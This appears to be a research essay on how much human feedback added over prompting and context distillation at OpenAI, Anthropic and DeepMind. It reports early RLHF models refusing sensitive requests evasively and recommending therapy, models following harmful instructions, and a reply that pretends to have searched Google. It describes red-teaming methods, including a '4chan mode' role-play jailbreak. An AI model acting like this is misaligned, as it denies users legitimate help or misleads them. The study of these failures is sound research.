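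### From a starting point to a step left out

Anthropic began using its distilled 52B model almost immediately. Bai and colleagues had people talk with it and collected about 44,000 choices of the more helpful reply and 42,000 of the more harmful one. They trained the first preference models on these choices, then started reinforcement learning from the distilled models.

Anthropic had dropped the distillation step by December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started RLHF directly from base models because they had seen little benefit from distillation and a much larger improvement from reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since a small head start matters less when later training changes the model a lot. But Anthropic had also improved its base models, which may have made the head start less useful.

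The same paper nevertheless used a method similar to context distillation. The researchers had an assistant trained to be helpful answer a provocative request. They then gave it written instructions to criticise its answer according to a principle, such as avoiding toxic or illegal content, and to rewrite the answer. They fine-tuned a base model on the original request and the rewritten answer, leaving out the instructions and the criticism. They did this for about 183,000 requests, with four rewritten answers to each. As in context distillation, the model learned to produce without instructions what another model had produced with them, but it learned from finished answers instead of token probabilities.

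*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the technique beyond assistant prompts. In one version, the model works through a problem in a "scratch-pad" before answering, then learns to give the same final answer directly. In another, it learns from worked examples. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, distilling the examples beat ordinary fine-tuning on them by 9%. Repeating the process also let the model learn from more examples than would fit in its context window, a possibility Askell and colleagues had suggested.

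### Context distillation in 2026

Researchers now use context distillation for many purposes besides making a model act like an assistant. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used it to train a model that grades other models' answers. The grader wrote assessments with an expert's feedback in its input. The researchers discarded the assessments that mentioned the feedback, then trained the grader on the rest with the feedback removed from its input. This worked as well as training on the same amount of the expert's full assessments, and both methods recovered about 80% of the performance gap.

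*P^2O* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with prompts that help a model solve problems during training, but it beat reinforcement learning alone only when it used context distillation. With distillation, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 60.5% from reinforcement learning without such prompts. When the researchers left the prompt in the model's input during training, accuracy fell to 55.6% because the model had come to depend on text that was missing from the test.

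The original reason for training a prompt's behavior into the model still applies. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for distillation because they otherwise have to stay in the context window for as long as a model is in use.

The method itself has changed to deal with the mismatch between training text and live conversation. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write its own replies without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt and the student's reply, and gives its probabilities for each token. The loss also reverses the order of the two distributions:

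D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) × ln[q(x)/p(x)]

Since the student's probabilities now weight the sum, the largest penalties fall on tokens that get a high probability from the student but a low one from the teacher. In the example about Peru, "What" contributes the most at the start, because the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.2. The older loss penalises the student mainly for giving "Lima" too little probability.

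Ye and colleagues tested both methods on models already trained as assistants, with one prompt written for medical questions and another for recognising harmful content. The figures are percentages of correct answers on about 500 test questions.

| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompt | Older distillation | Student's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
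| Medical | Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt in all six cases, whereas Anthropic's distilled models had done slightly worse than the prompted ones. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. These students trained on questions like those in the test, practice that the prompted models did not get, while Anthropic's students trained on general text and then had to hold open-ended conversations. The newer method's lead over the older one is less certain in any single case, since 500 questions give a standard error of about two percentage points, but it was ahead in five of the six.

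The newer method also did less damage to other abilities. After the researchers distilled the safety prompt into a small Qwen model, the model's accuracy on medical questions was about four points higher than with the older method. But the newer method is slower to train. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) compared the two on material from Wikipedia and found that the older method, which trains on the teacher's replies, improved the student faster but levelled off at a lower performance.

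Neither method controls what happens if someone puts the prompt back. Wang and colleagues tested this with 14 combinations of models and tasks, after training the students on their own replies. In eight, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The loss covers only the student's behaviour without the prompt, so training can change its behaviour with the prompt in unintended ways. Anthropic's 2021 loss has the same gap. Wang and colleagues added a second term that penalises differences between the student's answers with and without the prompt. This made such reversals less common in 12 of the 14 combinations, with an average reduction of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

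## How much did human feedback add to prompted models at OpenAI and Anthropic?

People preferred models trained on human feedback to prompted ones at both companies. At OpenAI, a prompt that took about an hour to find closed roughly half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and the RLHF model on customers' requests. At Anthropic, a model that imitated the HHH prompt was nearly as helpful as the RLHF models when a preference model picked the best of 64 replies. But the full HHH prompt gave no more protection than a prompt with one sample conversation when people tried to provoke Anthropic's models.

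### OpenAI's prompted GPT-3

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 they had trained on human feedback. They compared it with plain GPT-3 and with GPT-3 prompted into an "instruction-following" mode by a few examples placed before each request.

Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a competition to find the prompt. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prompts. The team ran GPT-3 with each prompt on a set of customers' requests and used InstructGPT's preference model to score the replies. One of Almeida's prompts got the highest score. The baseline therefore benefited slightly from human feedback, since the preference model had learned from people's rankings, but the team used that model only to choose among four prompts.

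About 40 contractors judged the replies. OpenAI had hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised harmful or sensitive content. Any two of them agreed on which reply was better about 73% of the time. Most had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and they ranked the models in much the same order.

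The requests came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and the test used only customers whose requests were not in the training data. Among the requests used to train the preference model, which came from the same source, 46% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only 8% were chat. The comparison therefore mostly tested how well models followed a single instruction, while Anthropic's workers held whole conversations.

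The researchers suspected that requests written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with requests that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The researchers left prompted GPT-3 out of this test because customers had already designed their requests to work well with GPT-3.

### How much of the gap the prompt closed

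The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Against the prompted GPT-3, it won 71% of the time, with a margin of four. Converted to Elo points, its leads were

400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15) ≈ 301 over plain GPT-3

400 × log₁₀(0.71/0.29) ≈ 156 over prompted GPT-3

The prompt removed 145 of the 301 points, or 48% of the gap. Given the margins of error, the share could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. Measured in win rates instead, the reduction was 40%, as InstructGPT's margin above an even 50% split fell from 35 percentage points to 21.

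Even these figures assume that Elo differences add up, and OpenAI's other results suggest that they do so only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues ranked the models, from worst to best, as plain GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and InstructGPT. If Elo differences added up exactly, InstructGPT would have beaten the SFT model less often than it beat prompted GPT-3, but it beat the SFT model slightly more often, 73% of the time.

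The same problem appears with two other baselines, which the researchers made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and from T0, public collections of language tasks with instructions.

| Model | Win rate against the SFT model | InstructGPT's expected win rate against it | InstructGPT's actual win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 30% | 87% | 78% |
| T0 | 27% | 88% | 79% |

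The expected win rates come from adding InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model to the SFT model's lead over the other model. In both cases, the direct comparison gave a smaller gap than expected. Bai and colleagues warned of this effect in Anthropic's data. If one model leads a second by two points on the preference model's scale, and the second leads a third by two, the first may lead the third by less than four. So "about half" reasonably describes what OpenAI's prompt achieved, but 48% is too precise.

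When contractors rated replies from 1 to 7, the FLAN and T0 models did about as well as the prompted GPT-3. An hour of experimenting with prompts had therefore worked about as well as training on a million examples, probably because those examples differed from what OpenAI's customers asked for. Public collections contain many tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification, while the customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

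Contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prompt. Human feedback therefore improved replies more than a hundredfold increase in parameters plus a good prompt, at least for these customers' requests.

InstructGPT's advantage comes from demonstrations as well as from people's choices between replies. Its training began with about 13,000 requests for which contractors had written the desired response, and the preference model then learned from rankings of replies to 33,000 requests. The SFT model, which was trained only on the demonstrations, placed between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which indicates that both kinds of data helped. Training the SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for 4.9 days), compared with 60 for InstructGPT and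 3,640 for GPT-3.

### Feedback made prompts work better

Some of InstructGPT's improvements appeared only when the prompt included a suitable instruction. Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity with sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. When they asked the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without this request, the two were about equally toxic. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

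This pattern suggests that the training made the model follow both good and bad instructions more closely. OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, so InstructGPT was not trained to refuse. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize truth and harmlessness instead. The researchers named the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

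The truthfulness results fit the same explanation. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 without any special instruction. When a prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the request, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

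InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few requests with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

### Anthropic's comparison with a distilled model

A month after OpenAI published its results, Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's first large comparison of a prompted assistant with RLHF models. The baseline was a 52B model with the HHH prompt distilled into its weights. This model was a close substitute for the prompted model but perhaps slightly weaker, since workers in 2021 had preferred the prompted model by about 28 Elo points. RLHF's lead over the prompted model may therefore have been smaller by that amount than its lead over the distilled one.

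As in 2021, each choice between two models' replies counted as a win. The researchers discarded choices about which the worker was unsure. If model A won N_A choices and model B won N_B, the log-likelihood of Elo scores E_A and E_B is

−N_A × ln(1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)) − N_B × ln(1 + 10^((E_A − E_B)/400))

The researchers chose the scores that made the results of all the comparisons most likely. If there were only two models and one won 60 of 100 comparisons, the best fit would put it 70 points ahead. With many models, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so the method finds the best overall fit.

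Workers compared the models' replies separately in two kinds of conversation. To measure helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-only task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. To measure harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which counted against the model that wrote it.

Anthropic trained two generations of RLHF models. The "static" models learned from about 96,000 choices about helpfulness and 44,000 about harmlessness, made in conversations with the distilled model or a reranked version of it. For the "online" models, the researchers added 22,000 choices about helpfulness from conversations with RLHF models that they retrained about weekly for five weeks. Workers clearly preferred the online models to the static ones. They also preferred RLHF models to distilled ones, by a roughly similar number of Elo points across model sizes.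 The researchers judged this gain to be far larger than the one from making a model bigger.

The online models had more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test of the weekly updates. They trained one 52B model on 44,000 choices from conversations with the distilled model, and another on the same number of choices split evenly among conversations with distilled, reranked and RLHF models. Workers preferred the second model. Some of the improvement therefore came from showing people better replies to choose between, which trains the preference model to tell good replies from very good ones.

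Anthropic hired professional writers to compose exemplary conversations, then had its online RLHF models answer the same messages. Workers preferred the answers from the model trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers' answers 56% of the time, a lead of 42 Elo points. They preferred those from the model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time, a lead of 7 points. The researchers advised caution because many of the writers' questions were easy, and said they could have thought of harder ones. When one researcher asked the RLHF model whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes.

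The workers' choices were also a noisy measure. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with broken web links. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50% and makes a real lead look smaller, so it does not undo the overall result. But a shared preference for confident replies could have exaggerated RLHF's lead.

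When the researchers converted the preference model's scores into Elo points, the scores significantly overestimated the improvement that workers reported. Much of the gap arose because the preference model had scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, while workers held whole conversations with the model under test.

### What reranking added to the distilled model

Bai and colleagues also tested using human feedback without further training the assistant. The distilled 52B model wrote k replies to each message, a preference model trained on human choices of the more helpful reply scored them, and the worker saw the one with the highest score. They tried k = 1, 4, 16 and 64, where k = 1 is the distilled model on its own. Workers clearly preferred the replies selected with higher values of k.

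Sampling many replies makes a rare good one likely to appear, just as it does a rare offensive one. Suppose the distilled model has a 5% chance of writing an excellent reply, and the preference model always ranks an excellent reply first. The worker's chance of seeing an excellent reply rises to 19% with four candidates, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The actual gain is smaller because the preference model makes mistakes.

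The researchers roughly estimated that the online RLHF models did at least as well as reranking with 64 replies. They were cautious because the reranking test used models from an earlier stage of the project. If the estimate is right, the distilled model could already write replies nearly as good as those of the RLHF models but seldom did so on the first attempt, and feedback improved helpfulness mostly by making such replies more common.

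The training curves gave some support to this idea. Let π₀ be the model before RLHF and π the model during it. For much of the training, the preference model's score rose in proportion to

√D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where D_KL measures how far the model's output has moved from its starting point. Bai and colleagues explained the square root with an approximation. For a small change of size δ in the model, the score changes in proportion to δ, but the divergence grows in proportion to δ². The score therefore grows with the square root of the divergence for as long as the change is small.

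*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or mainly concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours. It proposed that the second might correspond to the part of training where reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The paper presented this as a guess and conceded that the question may not be well defined. The guess is consistent with the improvement from reranking, because picking the best of several replies can't teach the model anything.

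RLHF takes a lot of computation once, after which the assistant needs the same amount of computation per reply as before. Reranking needs no further training of the assistant, but it multiplies the computation for every reply, and the user has to wait for all the candidates before seeing the first word. Anthropic raised its workers' pay when they pointed out that the reranked models were slower.

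### How well the preference model judged replies

The HHH comparisons of 2021, which test whether a model favours the better of two ready-made replies, also show what feedback added. Anthropic's 52B preference model chose correctly 86% of the time, far more often than the plain or distilled models. Google researchers had reported that people averaged 75%.

The preference model was confidently wrong only on items about honesty. In the worst case, where a person asks how the US presidential election works, it strongly favoured a reply in which the assistant pretends to have searched Google and says that a candidate needs the votes of 250 of the 270 electors. (A candidate actually needs 270 of 538.) In the better reply, the assistant apologises for not knowing and suggests using Google.

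In the HHH prompt, the assistant at first recommends Google or Wikipedia when asked about Bangladesh's election. Human feedback worked against this part of the prompt, presumably because workers who were not checking facts rewarded detailed answers. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback no longer penalises a model's errors properly once they become too subtle for people to notice.

The way the researchers tested the models may also explain part of the large gap between the preference model and the distilled model. A preference model scores each reply directly, whereas the 2021 method inferred a language model's choice from the probability it assigned to each reply. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues instead presented the two replies as a multiple-choice question and let the model reason before it answered. They used 438 comparisons, about half of them new and more difficult.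 Language models tested this way came close enough to the preference models that the researchers expected models larger than 52B to match them. The language models therefore probably already had some of the knowledge that seemed to come from feedback, although Anthropic had also improved its base models in the meantime.

### Harmless or merely evasive?

RLHF's contribution to harmlessness is harder to measure, because a model can score well by refusing to answer. Early in the project, many RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive message and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

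Bai and colleagues traced the model's refusals to how they had collected the data. Workers trying to provoke a model chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. The data therefore contained many examples of what an assistant should not do but, after the first turn, few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. A model could easily learn to say "I can't answer that", and the preference model would rate few other replies higher. The researchers had hoped the model would act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining its objection and trying to change the person's mind. They partly solved the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help.

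Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted within the preference models. A model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on choices about harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Large models trained on both kinds of data could learn to do both.

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic changed its instructions so that workers comparing two equally harmless replies had to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection. The difference in harmlessness between models trained only to be helpful and models trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the April paper. The researchers attributed this mainly to the new instructions, which penalised the evasive models, but they had also hired a different group of workers. Under the new instructions,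 the harmlessness score of the model trained for both goals fell late in its training.

Human feedback can also make a model more harmful if it rewards only helpfulness. The same researchers trained a model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 provocative messages. As training went on, the predicted harm rose for the model trained only to be helpful and fell for the one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The effect of RLHF therefore depends on what researchers ask people to reward, and a single figure can't capture it.

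### Nearly 39,000 attacks

The largest test of whether feedback protects a model better than a prompt is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which Anthropic published in September 2022. The researchers paid 324 US workers to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and collected 38,961 attempts. They used models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and made four kinds of assistant from each:

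- The "plain" model had a prompt with one sample conversation of three turns, so it was not a base model without a prompt.
- The prompted model had the fourteen conversations of the HHH prompt, either in its input or distilled into its weights.
- The reranked model wrote 16 replies with the prompted model, and a preference model kept the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model started from the prompted model and trained against the same preference model.

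The program assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each attack had two chances per turn to draw out a harmful reply. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. A preference model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation as a second measure.

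| Assistant | Attacks | Workers' own ratings of success | Worst reply, by preference-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one conversation | 5,152 | About the same as for prompted | No trend with size |
| Prompted, fourteen conversations | 21,957 | About the same as for plain | No trend with size |
| Reranked | 3,981 | Lowest | No trend with size, least harmful overall |
| RLHF | 7,871 | No clear trend with size | Less harmful as size grew, equal to reranked at 52B |

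The prompted model was no harder to provoke than the plain one on either measure. At 52B, the preference model scored the plain model as slightly less harmful, which the researchers called counter-intuitive. The prompted model received by far the most attacks because the researchers used 17,739 attacks on its 52B version to train the preference models.

In the preference-model scores, only the RLHF model became harder to provoke as it grew. This result deserves some caution because RLHF had trained the assistant to get high scores from such a model. The researchers noted that RLHF models should do well on this measure by design. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, and they showed no clear trend with size for any type of assistant.

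Reranking did well on both measures, so its advantage over the prompt is better supported. But the researchers thought the reranked models were often harmless because they were evasive. Both the reranked and the RLHF models still produced some very harmful replies.

The workers' ratings have weaknesses of their own. Three reviewers read 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B RLHF model, and rated their success on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker with Fleiss's kappa,

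κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It came to 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. With so much disagreement, a modest benefit from the HHH prompt could have gone unnoticed. The question of how to judge an attack is still open enough to have a paper of its own, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

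Uneven effort among the attackers is a less likely explanation for the results. About 50 people carried out some 80% of the attacks, and some were much better than others. But the main results stayed the same when the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the stated plan and the website that supplied the worker.

### Why attacks and fixed tests disagreed

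These results seem to contradict the fixed tests of 2021, in which the HHH prompt had reduced toxicity, especially in large models. The researchers' explanation was that the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation. Unlike a fixed opening, a person who gets a polite answer can rephrase the request, change the subject or build on a small concession. Scoring each conversation by its worst reply matters less, since the researchers got similar results when they averaged the scores.

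The baselines also differed. In the 2021 toxicity test, only the prompted model had a dialogue prompt, along with an explicit request for something non-toxic. In the 2022 attacks, both models had a dialogue prompt and neither had such a request. The later experiment therefore measured the effect of adding the rest of the HHH prompt to a single example conversation. Earlier results had shown that this effect was small in ordinary use, where people only slightly preferred the full prompt. If one polite conversation is enough to set up the assistant's character, both models may have benefited from prompting in a way that comparing them would not show.

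A third difference is the kind of harm. Toxicity scorers measure offensive language, but attackers also asked for advice on violence, theft and deceit. Requests for help with violence tended to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. The HHH prompt may prevent insults well but do little to prevent this kind of help, because its assistant is "happy to help with almost anything" and never has to refuse a dangerous request. A larger model that plays this character more faithfully might help an attacker more, which could explain the odd result at 52B. The paper doesn't test this directly, but it would fit Anthropic's finding that RLHF models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than those also trained to be harmless.

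Even the models trained for both goals had this kind of weakness. Anthropic's staff found that they could exploit the RLHF model's helpfulness by asking it to play a malevolent character. When they told it to enter "4chan mode", named after the web forum known for abusive posts, it gave harmful and offensive replies. None of the paid workers' nearly 39,000 attacks had used this method.

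## How much did human feedback add to a prompted model at DeepMind?

Human feedback made DeepMind's prompted model much harder to trick into breaking rules, and people preferred the trained version's replies. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues compared the prompted model, Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla (DPC), with the trained one, Sparrow. Sparrow was also better at supporting its answers with evidence. It chose the best of eight candidate replies to each message, though, and DPC also improved when it used this method. Sparrow did worse than DPC on two of three tests of social stereotypes.

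### How DPC supplied the first data

Before Sparrow existed, DPC wrote the replies that people judged. Paid raters did two tasks:

- In the preference task, a model wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's. The rater saw four possible replies, two based on a Google search and two written without one, and picked the best, which then continued the conversation. The rater also judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence shown beside it supported it.
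- In adversarial probing, the rater received one rule, tried to lead the assistant into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had.

The researchers trained reward models on these judgements and repeated both tasks with each improved assistant. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a later paper on a similar method, gives the total as more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

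DPC also remained the baseline. The researchers revised its prompt during the project in response to failures, and they gave the same prompts to every assistant they compared, including Sparrow. The comparison therefore measures what feedback added to a prompted model, but doesn't show what feedback would have achieved without a prompt.

### Twenty-three rules

Sparrow's rules break the goals "helpful, correct, and harmless" into 23 short instructions, such as to stay on topic and not to threaten anyone, give financial advice or claim to have feelings. DPC often broke the rules about helpfulness and correctness but seldom produced harmful language unless provoked, so the researchers drew the rules about harm from published work on harmful language instead of from DPC's failures. They also consulted a lawyer about the rules on professional advice.

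One of the prompt's false claims was that the assistant had been trained not to have political opinions. This became roughly true of Sparrow, which was trained on a rule that forbids the assistant from claiming to have opinions.

The researchers used DPC to test whether narrow rules work better than a single broad one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make DPC misbehave while it ran on either its normal prompt or the less safe one. In about half, people tried to make DPC break a particular rule. In the rest, they tried to get it to say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. People assigned a particular rule were more likely to get DPC to break it than people given the broad goal. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the second group rarely thought of.

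Narrow rules also made the results easier to judge. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.53 for whether DPC had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it had been harmful in general. The researchers then trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule, one that judged the rules separately and one that gave a single verdict. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen conversation that broke a rule above a randomly chosen one that didn't.

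| Classifier | AUC with all the training data | AUC with half |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each rule | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Single verdict | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The classifier that judged each specific rule did better with half of the data than the classifier that judged the broad rule did with all of it. Needing less data matters because someone has to provoke and read offensive text for every training example. The test set had only about 160 conversations, but the gap was wide. The broad rule was still useful because at least 19 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

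### Imitation, reinforcement and selection

Glaese and colleagues used the raters' judgements in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they trained Chinchilla to imitate the replies that raters preferred, along with good replies from probing conversations in which the assistant broke no rule.

For reinforcement learning (RL), the researchers started from the SFT model and rewarded replies using a preference model and a rule model. The rule model estimated the probability that the assistant had broken a given rule. They put the two scores on a common scale and added them, along with smaller rewards for valid and concise replies. They trained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, partly to save memory.

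Some training conversations began with questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Others continued real conversations between raters and the assistant, or began with provocative questions that a prompted Chinchilla had generated using the method of Perez and colleagues. Sparrow also generated conversations of up to 12 messages, producing both the user's messages and the assistant's.

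The third method was reranking. With eight candidates, written "@8", the program works as follows:

1. The model writes four replies without searching.
2. It also writes two search queries, and the program takes two results for each.
3. The model writes one reply based on each of the four results.
4. The reward models score all eight replies, and the program shows the one with the highest score.

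The score combines preference with rule-following:

score = [eʳ / (eʳ + eᵐ)] × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Here, r is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and cᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. A reply with r = m and every cᵢ equal to 1 scores 0.5.

This formula penalizes a single violation only lightly. Suppose it covers all 23 rules, and a reply has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22. The rule part of the score is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If the reply's preference score is two points above average, its total is 0.88 × 0.82, or 0.72, which is higher than the score of the harmless reply of average appeal.

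*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* identifies a related weakness in Sparrow's method, which doesn't fit a model to make the combined reward rank replies in the right order. The paper's own method does, and it also replaces most of the human labour with judgements by an AI.

These methods produced the assistants in the comparison:

| Assistant | Chinchilla's weights | How it produces a reply |
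|---|---|---|
| DPC, never search | Unchanged | Writes one reply without evidence |
| DPC, always search | Unchanged | Searches, then writes one reply |
| DPC, choose search | Unchanged | Searches if the label for a search query is more probable than its own name |
| DPC@8 | Unchanged | Reward models pick from eight replies |
| SFT, choose search | Trained by imitation | Same as DPC, choose search |
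| SFT@8 | Trained by imitation | Reward models pick from eight replies |
| RL@2 | Trained by RL | Reward models pick from two replies, one with a search |
| RL@8 (Sparrow) | Trained by imitation, then RL | Reward models pick from eight replies |

DPC@8 is only partly a prompted baseline, because a prompted base model generates its replies but reward models trained on human feedback select the one shown to the user. Comparing it with Sparrow therefore isolates the effect of training the assistant. To measure the combined effect of training and selection, Sparrow has to be compared with a DPC that generates only one reply.

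### Which replies people preferred

To measure helpfulness, the researchers used 200 opening messages. Half were ELI5 questions, and half came from conversations in which raters had asked Sparrow about facts. At each turn, a rater chose among replies from three assistants: the one under test, DPC without search, and DPC with a search every time. The researchers showed three replies because raters who saw only two might choose based on whether a reply had a source instead of reading both carefully.

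If the three assistants are equally good, each should win a third of the choices. But an assistant can win more without writing better replies. Suppose that for half of the messages raters always prefer a reply that uses search, and for the other half they always prefer one that doesn't. An assistant that always chose correctly whether to search, and otherwise wrote exactly like DPC, would tie with the better baseline on each message and win 50% of the choices. Some of the gain in this test could therefore come from knowing when to search.

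Sparrow had the best combination of preference rate and resistance to probing. Reranking raised the preference rate of all three kinds of model, including DPC, so some of the benefit of human feedback didn't require changing the assistant's weights. Anthropic had seen the same effect when it reranked its distilled model's replies.

### How often people could break the rules

In the probing test, raters tried to make each assistant break one of 18 rules. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. DeepMind's announcement of Sparrow, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), says the company's "original dialogue model" broke rules roughly three times as often, which implies about 24%. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 20% for the baseline, or two and a half times Sparrow's rate. Rounding could explain the difference.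 By either figure, feedback prevented at least 60% of the violations.

At the remaining 8% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 89% against a baseline with a 20% success rate.

The test counts only violations of the rule the rater was trying to get the assistant to break, so an assistant that kept that rule but broke another would pass. The same rater also judged whether the attempt had worked, and raters sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation.

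Both SFT and RL lowered the rate of rule-breaking compared with DPC, and Sparrow improved on most of the individual rules. Training did not help with five of them:

- no stereotypes
- no insults
- no microaggressions (subtle slights against a group)
- no medical advice
- no legal advice

Glaese and colleagues suggested three reasons. Sparrow's searches included forums, so it often found web pages that seemed to support medical advice or even a stereotype. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. Finally, many of the people who chose the best replies had never done the rule tasks, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing.

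The failure on medical advice is the most surprising, because the prompt that Sparrow shared with DPC includes an example of the assistant declining to give any. A search result that answered the question may have influenced Sparrow's reply more than the example and the training did. If so, this was a drawback of giving the assistant evidence, which improved its replies in most other respects.

### Training for preference alone

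Another experiment separated the effects of the two rewards. The researchers trained several RL models from Chinchilla, without search or reranking, and varied the reward and the training conversations. For each model, they measured how often people preferred its replies to DPC's and how often people could make it break a rule.

When the researchers rewarded only preference, people liked the replies much more than DPC's, but the model broke more rules. Rewarding rule-following lowered the violation rate, as did adding conversations in which people or models tried to provoke the assistant. The model with both changes broke the fewest rules, and people still clearly preferred its replies to DPC's.

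In a blog post on the paper, Silverton Consulting reads a chart by eye and estimates that this last model had a rule-breaking rate of about 7% and a preference rate of almost 70%. If these rough estimates are close, the preference rate is similar to the 71% that InstructGPT achieved against prompted GPT-3. They would also mean that the low rule-breaking rate did not depend on search or reranking, since the full Sparrow used both and did not break rules less often.

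The preference-only result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a model trained only to be helpful became more harmful as training went on. A rater who wants a useful answer may prefer a reply that gives medical advice over one that declines to. DPC was the safer assistant in this case, so adding human feedback does not always improve on a prompt.

### How well evidence supported the answers

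DeepMind announced that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time when asked a factual question. This figure covers only replies where Sparrow showed evidence. The table below also gives the evidence rate, how often each assistant showed evidence when raters thought a reply needed it. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all such replies that had good support.

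| Assistant | Supported and plausible, when it showed evidence | Evidence rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, choose search | 57% ± 2.9 | 84% | 48% |
| DPC, always search | 61% ± 1.1 | 100% | 61% |
| RL@2 | 68% ± 2.7 | 87% | 59% |
| DPC, choose search | 70% ± 3.5 | 70% | 49% |
| DPC@8 | 71% ± 2.4 | 88% | 62% |
| SFT@8 | 76% ± 2.2 | 91% | 69% |
| RL@8 (Sparrow) | 78% ± 2.8 | 84% | 66% |

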